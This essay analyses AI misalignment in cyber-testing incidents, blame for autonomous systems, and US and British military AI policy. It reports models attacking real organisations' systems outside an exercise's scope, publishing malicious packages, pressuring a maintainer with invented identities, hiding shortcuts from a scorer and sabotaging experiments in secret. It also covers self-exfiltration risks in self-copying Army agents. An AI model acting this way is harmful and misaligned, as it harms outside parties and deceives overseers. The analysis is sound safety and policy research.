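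Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had written early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was on a simulated internet. An internal research model attacked other organisations' systems but stopped after realising that one belonged to a real company.

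Anthropic initially considered this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had a false belief, which their instructions had encouraged, and they did what the exercise required. In September, after more detailed work, Anthropic withdrew part of that judgement. It also reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

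The September assessment identifies two forms of misalignment. Anthropic calls them *biased reasoning*, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, the tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. The researchers relied mainly on examining the models' actions and written reasoning. They also asked the models follow-up questions and did reruns, in which they changed something at one point in the original record and let the model continue from there. Anthropic puts more trust in the written reasoning and the answers than in the reruns, which are harder to interpret.

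In a test for bias, fresh copies of Mythos 5 assessed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself and judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, while it was deliberating about the question. The mistakes leaned heavily towards the conclusion that let the model continue, whereas a model that was simply unreliable at reading evidence would make mistakes in both directions.

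The researchers also tried correcting the false belief, as a tester would correct the supply planner's map. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. When they inserted a flat statement that the system was live on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of reruns it still searched for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's belief affected what it did, but only near certainty made it abandon its original route every time.

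Reminders of the limits worked for a short time. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in 40% if it had taken three more steps since. An officer who explains the limits of a search at dusk therefore might not be able to rely on the agent to follow them until dawn, although the experiment began from a point where the model was already on a harmful course.

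Anthropic had some grounds for optimism in July because the research model had stopped by itself. When the researchers reran the moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each group of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time, since $1-0.945^{20}\approx0.68$. If the decisions depend on one another, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, so the model's stopping once is poor evidence that it is disposed to behave well.

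The researchers got much better results when they told the research model that, if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by giving a reason. Every time, it then gave up within four steps of its original target disappearing. A navy could do the same for its drones by making "I can't find an unknown ship by legitimate means" an acceptable report. The result is also evidence against any deep attachment to the flag, since a system determined to get it by any means would not have given up.

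### Misalignment or a badly specified task?

Several outside experts blamed the people who built the tests. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, the head of one security company called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and rejected the idea of an autonomous rebellion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four Anthropic incidents happened in tests by the same supplier, and concludes that the fault lay in the supply chain for evaluations. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), a security executive found it unsurprising that an AI given a goal and free to choose its methods would meet the goal in ways its users never meant to allow.

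A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes it harder to blame everything on the faulty connection. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, IST reports, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

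| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's four incidents | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Solve cybersecurity problems | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | Retrieve a flag from a simulated network |
| What the agents worked towards | Credit from the scorer | The flag | The flag |
| Internet access | Unintended | Unintended, through a misconfiguration | Intended |
| Best argument for a badly specified task | The prompt is unpublished, and some problems may have been impossible | The models had false information and no list of permitted targets | Open internet access left many real systems within reach |
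| Best argument for misalignment | The agents sought credit without doing the work, and hid it | Mythos 5 carried on despite strong signs that its targets were real | No faulty connection can explain the behaviour |

OpenAI's agents pursued the score instead of the task, whereas Anthropic's models kept to the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond it, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. But the people who set the exercise wanted the models to get the flag only from the fictional target, and the models gave that condition too little weight. This counts as misalignment under the definition used here, because "get the flag" and "get the flag without harming anyone outside the exercise" are different objectives.

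A bad instruction could still be most of the cause. If so, a better one should stop the behaviour, and the reruns roughly test this. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. With Mythos 5, a reminder worked for only a few steps, and strong evidence that the target was real made little difference. The same misconfigured test therefore seems to have exposed mainly a specification problem in Opus 4.7 and something closer to a wrong learned priority in Mythos 5.

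Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would do outside a simulation. Anthropic found no single cause in its training, but adding more alignment exercises reduced the bias.

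### From company tests to military use

None of the agents in these experiments and incidents was a fielded military system. Most were in simulations or in tests with some of their normal safeguards switched off. Lynch and colleagues mention one case from ordinary use, in which an autonomous agent proposed a change to a widely used software library and, after a volunteer rejected it, published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a reversal. In March 2026, before the summer's incidents became public, CNAS wrote that misalignment had been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems. Those incidents had real victims, but they happened during tests, so they don't establish how often agents go wrong in normal service.

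An armed force would need more than a report that something went wrong to recognise such a case. If a patrol drone ignored an enemy vessel, investigators would have to find out what the commander intended, what the drone had detected and whether it would ignore the vessel again under slightly different conditions. After a real mission, they may have only a flight log and the fact that a ship is missing. Anthropic had complete transcripts and the models themselves, and could rerun a decision many times, but its first explanation was still an operational fault. Without the second investigation, the inquiry into Mythos 5 would probably have ended with a recommendation to check the network settings.

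## Does saying that a system has goals excuse the people behind it?

When Anthropic reported biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, it was describing faults in something it had trained, run and connected to the internet. But a reader could easily take the words as an excuse for the company, because calling someone reckless usually means blaming them. For this reason, several writers object to saying that machines have goals and motives. They are more concerned with who escapes blame than with whether such descriptions predict a machine's behavior well.

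### Servants that somebody owns

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has made the strongest moral case for calling machines tools. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person. People design robots, build them, switch them on and set their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. The chain of causes therefore leads back to somebody's decision, however long it is. If a tool does damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made, and Bryson sees no reason to treat robots differently.

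Bryson applies this to the battlefield, where some researchers hoped to build robots that would make ethical decisions. She compares blaming such a robot to blaming the American privates who abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq as a few "bad apples". Bryson places ultimate responsibility on the chain of command that created the conditions there.

A more ordinary example shows how responsibility can shrink without anyone lying. A train fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning. A human clerk might have apologised and found the passengers a taxi to the airport, but the ticket machine can't. The railway now owes its passengers only what the machine can do, and it decided how much to spend on the machine.

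In September 2010, British researchers from several fields drafted similar rules, which were later formally published in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The researchers call robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools", and hold that humans are the responsible agents. Responsibility can extend beyond the user. Designers may have to think ahead because a robot can learn, owners may have to supervise users, and a designer and a user can share the fault. The last rule requires that people can find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps from a register like the British one for cars. Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the rules grew out of a fear that a company or a government could set a robot up as responsible for human lives, because people identify with machines so eagerly.

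Bryson's 2010 essay calls a robot "an agent, an actor" and grants that an autonomous one has its own motivational structure, but adds that "we choose those motivations". That last claim is too strong for a trained system. In the coin experiment, the researchers always put the coin against the right-hand wall during training. They chose the levels and the reward, but nobody chose the goal the system learned, which was to run right. The moral argument still holds, because people can be held responsible for what their choices produce as well as for what they chose.

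### The quarrel over "rogue"

After the attack on Hugging Face, a New York Times article described AI bots "going rogue". Deven Desai, who teaches business law at Georgia Tech, replied in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. Desai objects mainly that the word suggests the agents were beyond their makers' control and the companies could have done little. The "WarGames" problem, named after a 1983 film in which an AI plays a game that could set off a real nuclear war, is that a program with a fixed objective and no stated limits will try every option that serves the objective. Computer scientists have known this for decades, so a company that leaves out the limits should not be surprised when it happens.

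Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe what makers can do instead. Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Desai and Riedl don't want to apply it directly to software, which they say needs different treatment from the incentives and penalties that work on human agents. They use it as a list of harms to design against, such as an agent exceeding its authority. One of their remedies is the application programming interface (API), through which one program requests services from another. If a navy's fuel system accepts requests for at most ten tonnes, it will refuse a planning program's request for fifty, whatever the reason for it. They also find that computer science has neglected the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to include it when training models.

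Limits of this kind only work if somebody enforces them. CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, describes a user who asked an agent to move them up a gym's waiting list. The gym's booking software displayed restrictions to people but didn't enforce them, and the agent cancelled somebody else's reservation. Desai could fairly answer that the gym should have fixed its software, but CSIRO adds that nobody can predict every route a capable agent will find. An interface also can't help when the wrong action is permitted. The patrol drone must be allowed to follow ships, and its interface couldn't stop it from following a listed fishing boat without information about which ships matter.

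Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls “rogue” an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. Moody still takes the incidents seriously. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator. Moody notes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. A headline about rogue agents gives readers little reason to ask when the company found out.

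Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a broader complaint about the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. Salvaggio calls its picture of AI the "system from nowhere", because it describes what AI does without naming the people who set the goals. The same change runs through a series of official definitions:

| Definition | What it includes about objectives | What it includes about design |
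|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined objectives" | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Autonomy varies between systems, with no mention of design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | "Designed to operate" returns |
| UN panel, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

The panel's report also states that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. Salvaggio objects that training on human feedback strengthened the habit and that executives released the result, under a business model that depends on keeping users engaged. This explanation is better than the panel's because it identifies decisions that people could have made differently. It also involves a proxy, since the training increased people's approval, which stood in for good answers. Salvaggio calls such behaviour engineered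 rather than emergent, but engineers can produce a behaviour without intending it.

Like the definition Wood and colleagues adopt, the older one that Salvaggio prefers excludes objectives that nobody defined, because it covers only "human-defined" ones. The OECD's word "implicit" can include them, while the panel doesn't mention objectives at all, which supports neither side. A definition could address both concerns by referring to objectives that people set or that result from the training people chose.

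Salvaggio also argues that models did not learn to lie, because developers gave them prompts that didn't rule out lying as a way to reach the objective. That explains why a lie was possible, but not why Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged its assigned experiment in secret while most other models in the same scenario never did. A buyer choosing between those models needs to know about that difference, as does anyone who wants to hold Google accountable for it.

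People who say "rogue" don't always mean to excuse anyone. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that building AI that could go rogue and kill people is endangerment, and that prosecutors should consider charges. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by Yoshua Bengio, one of the UN panel's chairs, includes among rogue AIs systems that people design badly without realising it. But the word is a poor description even when it excuses nobody. A rogue has usually abandoned an earlier loyalty, whereas the drone that shadowed a ferry had never acquired the goal of finding unknown ships and was doing what it had learned in training.

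### Why predicting a goal doesn't settle the blame

Correct predictions about what the planner will do don't settle whether the supplier should pay for the missing fuel. If the prediction is that the planner will refill the depot by Thursday, an officer can check it on Thursday. Whether the supplier should pay is a judgement about what the supplier promised, knew and could have prevented.

Farmers hold a dog's owner responsible for what the dog does, even though the dog has goals of its own. If a dog chases sheep whenever it gets the chance, its owner can predict what will happen when the gate is open, and that knowledge makes it worse to leave the gate open.

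In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that we must settle AI's place in society by reasoning about what ought to be, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. This helps explain why a discovery about a machine can't transfer blame to it. An experiment can show whether the drone seeks silent ships, but people decide whether to treat the drone as responsible, and they can decide not to, whatever the experiment shows.

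Foreseeing a wrong goal also adds to a maker's duties. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand gave a rule of thumb for negligence. If $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss, then leaving out the precaution is negligent when

$$B<PL$$

Suppose test flights over listed boats that have their transponders off would cost the drone's developer $200,000, and an enemy vessel slipping through the strait would do $50 million of damage. A developer who expects only breakdowns might put the chance that the flights would prevent such a loss at 0.1%. The expected loss is then $50,000, less than the cost of the flights, so skipping them looks sensible. A developer who knows about the coin game might put the chance at 5%, which makes the expected loss $2.5 million and skipping the flights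 negligent. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, but they ask what a reasonable developer should have known, so a developer can't avoid liability by refusing to read the research.

A supplier might answer that nobody could have predicted this particular behaviour. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI lends this defence some support, noting that today's AI agents may respond differently to the same input and that their actions are difficult to predict. But just as the dog's owner doesn't have to know which sheep the dog will chase, the developer only has to foresee that a drone trained where every unknown ship is silent may learn to look for silence. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes another legal route that depends less on foresight, a proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked axle.

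Military suppliers may be harder to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over defective designs on three conditions: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A drone that follows silent boats could meet every specification, and a supplier that never looked for a wrong goal has no known danger to warn about. To prevent this, a navy could write a contract that requires the supplier to look for wrong goals and hand over what it finds.

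### When the operator takes the blame

Calling a system a tool can shift blame from its designers to the person using it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human with little control over the system takes the blame for an accident, and this protects the technology's reputation.

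One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The wings met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but the ones on this aircraft had not yet been replaced.

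The French investigators named several causes, including the way the systems gave feedback to the crew, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification rules, under which an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This autopilot had met that standard, so under that rule only the human could have failed.

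By contrast, the manufacturer took the blame for accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s whose software had plainly malfunctioned. When a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. Elish adds that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, so there was no early rush to blame the operator.

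The two cases suggest that the operator of a drone with a wrong goal could be blamed for what the drone does. If the drone is seen as a tool, a failure can only be explained as a breakdown or misuse. If the camera, radio and software all pass inspection, misuse is the only explanation left.

Bryson and the drafters of the British principles could reasonably reply that they never asked anyone to stop there. The Abu Ghraib comparison is a warning against blaming the person at the bottom. Talk of goals doesn't protect operators either. A navy could claim that everybody knew the drone had its own habits, so the lieutenant on watch should have monitored it more closely. Elish reports that in 1986 a newspaper quoted an expert praising an Airbus as smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Later pilots were still blamed despite this high opinion of the machine.

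### Six nights of following the wrong boats

Suppose a navy buys a surveillance agent that directs several drones over a strait. Like the single patrol drone, it learned in a simulator where every unknown ship had its transponder off. War begins, and the local fishing boats turn off their transponders. For six nights the agent sends its drones after them and reports each as an unknown vessel, with sharp pictures. The lieutenant on watch can recall the drones but doesn't compare the pictures with the navy's list of local boats. On the seventh night an enemy vessel broadcasting a merchant ship's identity lays mines, and one of them sinks a supply ship.

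Investigators who describe the agent as a tool check the cameras and data links and find nothing broken. The order was clear and the manual told the operator to confirm every contact, so they find that the lieutenant failed to supervise the system. They recommend more training, and the next lieutenant gets the same agent. More careful investigators who also called the agent a tool would treat it as a badly designed product and question the developer, but they would need a reason to suspect the design of a system that had passed every check.

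Investigators who describe the agent as pursuing a goal start by looking for what the boats had in common. They ask the crew of one fishing boat to switch its transponder on and off, and watch the drones leave and come back. Then they ask who built a simulator without fishing boats that had their transponders off, who accepted the agent without testing it on such a boat, and who told the lieutenant about the risk. The lieutenant still has to explain not looking at the list for six nights.

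| | What the tool description asks | What the goal description adds |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Give a clear and lawful order, and make sure someone can recall the drones | Ask what the agent will do if local boats change their habits, and have someone check a sample of contacts each night |
| Buyer | Specify range, picture quality and failure rate, test them, and record who is responsible for the system | Obtain the training record, test with listed boats silent, and require the supplier to report signs of a wrong goal |
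| Developer | Build to the specification, repair defects and warn of known limits | Look for conditions that never varied in training, and test other goals that would have earned the same reward |

Every duty in the middle column still applies when the system is described as having goals. The additions require money and time, and a navy at war might decide to accept the risk instead. In that case, the commander who accepts the risk should sign for it, so that the decision doesn't fall to the lieutenant by default.

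Replacing people with an AI agent can also leave fewer people to answer for what happens. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that if only humans are responsible, then every robot that does a person's job replaces a responsible agent with one that isn't. A crewed patrol boat would have had a lookout, a navigator and a captain, any of whom might have recognised a neighbour's fishing boat, but with the agent there is only a lieutenant with a screen. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons such as corporations have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace, whereas an AI agent can act without any such person.

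Recording a name in a register solves only part of this. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI*, warns that responsibility may formally stay with humans while the practical ability to understand and intervene is split among operators, companies and cloud providers. At OpenAI, the agents' unauthorised messages had been visible since May, but nobody understood their significance until a security alert in July. If the lieutenant is to answer for the agent, the navy has to provide the list of boats, time to check it and some idea of what to look for.

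### What the two sides still dispute

Bryson, Desai and those who describe systems by their goals agree about a good deal if predicting what a system will do is kept separate from deciding who is to blame. None of them needs to blame the software. All of them can expect a system to reach its objective in ways nobody wanted, and can hold its maker responsible for anticipating this. They can also agree on how to describe deception. Csernatoni explains that a system that has found a shortcut and expects someone to grade its work may hide the shortcut to get a good grade, without any malice.

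They still differ over how much of the problem is old. Desai's "WarGames" problem fits the drone that shadowed a ferry, since its designers gave it a bad objective and could have written a better one. It fits the fishing boats less well, because there the reward was right and the drone learned something else. Telling developers to specify their objectives and limits more carefully would not have been enough in that case, because they would also have had to find out what the drone had learned.

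The other dispute is about how wording affects the public. Desai, Moody and Salvaggio all fear that a certain way of talking makes people overlook the companies, and they may be right even if the talk is accurate. An experiment could test this by giving two groups accounts of the Hugging Face attack that differ only in whether the agents or OpenAI are the subject of each sentence, then asking how much OpenAI should pay. If the group that read about the agents was more lenient, writers would have good reason to name the maker whenever they describe a system's goals. This takes only a few more words, as in "OpenAI trained and ran agents that sought credit from a scorer and attacked another company to get it."

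## Do military policy and testing look for wrong objectives?

Somebody in the navy had to accept the surveillance agent before it went to sea, and that person's checks would have depended on the rules in force. American and British rules mostly cover whether a system works reliably and who is responsible for it. Some also allow a tester to look for a wrong objective.

### What American policy asks of a system

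The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires testers to show that an autonomous weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again.

If the patrol drone carried missiles, a careful tester could use these rules to find its fault. The tester could play an adaptive enemy by broadcasting a merchant ship's identity, and would see the drone fly past. But another tester could satisfy the same rules by jamming the radio and dazzling the camera, without learning which ships the drone looks for.

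The directive covers only weapons and exempts cyber capabilities. It therefore does not apply to the unarmed patrol drone, the fuel planner or an agent that breaks into enemy networks, although a planner that leaves a division without fuel could do more harm than many weapons.

The Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI applies more widely. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by Congress's audit office, the GAO, on 14 October 2026, traces its history. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020, added six "tenets" in a memo of May 2021, and divided the work into 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan. One of the 2020 principles comes close to the problem of wrong goals because it requires that people be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour, but this helps only if they notice the behaviour.

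The tenets concern governance, the trust of the troops, the product's life cycle, requirements, cooperation with partners and the workforce. The one on trust calls for testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. The patrol drone would do well on all of these in peacetime. It would report high confidence even in wartime, since it would be right that the boat below had no transponder signal. The tenet on requirements could help, but again only if somebody thought to write a requirement about listed boats that go silent.

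The tenets are not binding in the way an order is. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the document is a memo, not a department instruction, though it indicates what the department wants.

### "Imperfect alignment" and the case for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

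It is hard to know which risk he was accepting because, as CNAS points out, the strategy doesn't define alignment. The lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office defines it as a measure of whether AI models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". CNAS uses the word more narrowly, for whether a system pursues the intended objective.

The lexicon's definition could cover the hoarding fuel planner, since hoarding is a behaviour and the commander would prefer that it stopped. But the definition doesn't specify whose preferences count, or in which conditions to measure them. A tester could give the planner a high score for its answers about the value of soldiers' lives without checking whether it hoards fuel. Talk of "values" also makes alignment sound political. In the strategy, Hegseth separately bans models with ideological "tuning" and orders benchmarks for objectivity,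 which are meant to make models answer truthfully. But the planner could truthfully report how much fuel is in the depot and still keep hoarding it.

The case for speed is serious because commercial models improve so quickly that an army that spends a year testing one may go to war with a system its enemy has already surpassed. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". The department wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it wants operators to try them early and report back within days. Early use does find faults that laboratory testers did not anticipate.

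Whether the trade is a good one depends on the system. Suppose a new supply planner would save an army 100 tonnes of fuel a month, and testers want a month to look for a wrong objective. If there is a 5% chance that it has one, and the tests would catch half of such cases, the delay pays for itself only when an undetected wrong objective would cost more than

$$\frac{100}{0.05\times0.5}=4{,}000\ \text{tonnes}.$$

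The army should probably skip the extra month for a planner that stocks a training base, but if the planner supplies a division in combat, 4,000 tonnes may matter little compared with a lost battle. Hegseth's sentence applies equally to both. His seven leading projects range from agents for office work to Agent Network, which covers everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

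The strategy also requires monthly figures on how fast projects deploy AI, and other figures on how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but none on alignment. The usage and impact figures will be the main basis for future funding. Usage is only a proxy for military value, since an office could score well by making its staff draft every email with AI, even if this didn't help anybody fight.

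Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and the tenets are department policy, not statute, so in principle the board could waive them too. The 30-day target gives evaluators less time than Anthropic needed to recognise misalignment in its own cyber incidents, and the evaluators would be looking for a problem that had not yet caused an incident.

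### Two other approaches

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022 and makes named senior officers responsible for applying them. The reliability principle requires that a system perform as expected within set limits, and that its users keep checking this as it learns or moves to new surroundings. Another principle requires those in charge to reduce unintended harm.

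The duty to check again in new surroundings gives a British tester a better chance of finding the fault than a single acceptance test would. If the patrol drone moved from the North Sea to the Gulf, someone would have to ask whether its test results still held. But if war broke out in the same strait, the water, the ships and the drone would be unchanged, and an officer might not recognise forty transponders going silent as a new environment. The checks would catch the fault if the officer recognised the change and if working "as expected" meant finding unknown ships rather than sending sharp pictures.

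DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, comes closer to testing for an objective. It deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as which casualty a medic should treat first when there are too many to treat at once. Researchers give experienced people such cases and infer their priorities from their choices. They then build software that decides according to a given person's priorities and measure how closely its choices match that person's, which the programme calls "alignment". They also ask whether people would be willing to delegate to the software.

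This method compares a system's priorities with a person's, whereas a reliability test would only count errors. It could still miss a learned proxy. For example, if the worst casualty in every case were lying down, software that preferred patients on the ground would match the medic's choices, but could later pass over a soldier bleeding to death while propped against a wall. Researchers could detect this by varying the patients' posture. The method is also designed for single hard choices, so it would reveal little about a small bias that builds up over many easy ones.

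### Ten projects and a new law

GAO's review shows how far actual projects apply the tenets. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the figures.

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten offices |
|---|---|
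| Steps towards governance of the project | 10 had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies in their guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | 7 planned it, 3 didn't know |
| Requirements that matched the tenets | 4 had none |

Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may excuse a few of the gaps. GAO also cautions that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 by February 2026 and probably has more. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to three in four, given a result of four in ten. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so it can't show the effects of the push for speed.

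These questions are about whether oversight exists. An office could have answered all of them well and still accepted the drone that follows silent boats. Monitoring is the measure most likely to catch the problem, if someone checks what kind of ship the drone keeps finding as well as whether its pictures are sharp. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have harmless projects, or they may not have looked for risks.

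The department has few staff who could teach others to look for wrong objectives. It authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people in 2023, but the division had only three by February 2026. A council that was meant to settle problems across the department didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials at four of the ten components told GAO that collaboration could have helped them during that time. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished. GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and act on staffing. The department agreed, but NPR confirmed that it had done neither by 22 October.

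Congress has asked for more in the defence authorisation act for 2026. CNAS describes three relevant sections. Section 1533 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Section 1535 requires a senior committee to prepare policy for advanced AI before it arrives. Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them, including commercial models for classified work.

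Because these are statutes, the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But Congress gave the department until June 2027 to develop the assessment framework, so models bought in the meantime don't have to meet it. The law also leaves much of the framework's content to officials, who could satisfy much of the law with measures of accuracy and security. CNAS wants them to include alignment while the framework is still being developed. GAO is less confident that the department will act on its own, and recommends that Congress consider ordering it to carry out earlier GAO advice on AI.

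### ECHOTRIBBLE

The question of objectives is unusually pressing for ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme the US Army is planning. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October, reports that Army Cyber Command wants AI agents that can move through computer networks by themselves and "neutralize" targets. A document for possible contractors describes the programme as mainly offensive and explains that neutralising a threat could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting it. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) repeats The Intercept's comparison of the system to a computer worm, which moves from device to device until it reaches its target.

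Much of this was already public. For *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) went through the website of the innovation centre that runs the programme with the command. The software "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on networks cut off from all others. In an example on the Army's slides, it lands on a laptop, finds nearby devices and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Companies sent in 65 proposals. Five presented theirs in October, and the Army chose one on 8 October without naming the company.

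In the slides, the prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. In mid-October the winner was still waiting for a contract, so either the date has slipped or the Army has drastically shortened the schedule.

"Neutralised" is an easy word to turn into a bad proxy. Suppose developers train agents on a practice network and award a point when the target computer stops answering. An agent could earn the point by shutting down the router that the target shares with a hospital. One expert in Stanciuc's report described this worry: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" A test that counted neutralised targets would record a success each time the agent shut down the router.

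David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it is "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, and said that AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems other than their intended targets. Krueger's organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but he is right about the incidents. Investigators could read every step the models took in those cases. But on an isolated network, the Army might learn what its agent had done only afterwards, if at all, and couldn't send a correction.

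CNAS names two abilities that could make misalignment hard or impossible to reverse. One is helping to develop further AI systems, because a misaligned model could pass its faults on to its successors. The other is *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there beyond its operators' control. ECHOTRIBBLE's designers also want software that copies itself to outside computers. The copy on an iPad would presumably be a small program and not a large language model, so this isn't yet self-exfiltration in CNAS's sense. But every copy would carry any fault in the original, and recalling them all would be much harder than recalling a drone.

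The Army's public statements are more cautious than its documents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that staff ask daily whether a human or an agent should answer for a given risk, and that so far humans answer for all of them. About ten people in a new task force build the agents and train each for a particular work role, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. But Eubank was describing agents that hunt for intruders on the department's own network, where staff can watch them. The command didn't reply when The Intercept asked how it would prevent accidental damage by ECHOTRIBBLE.

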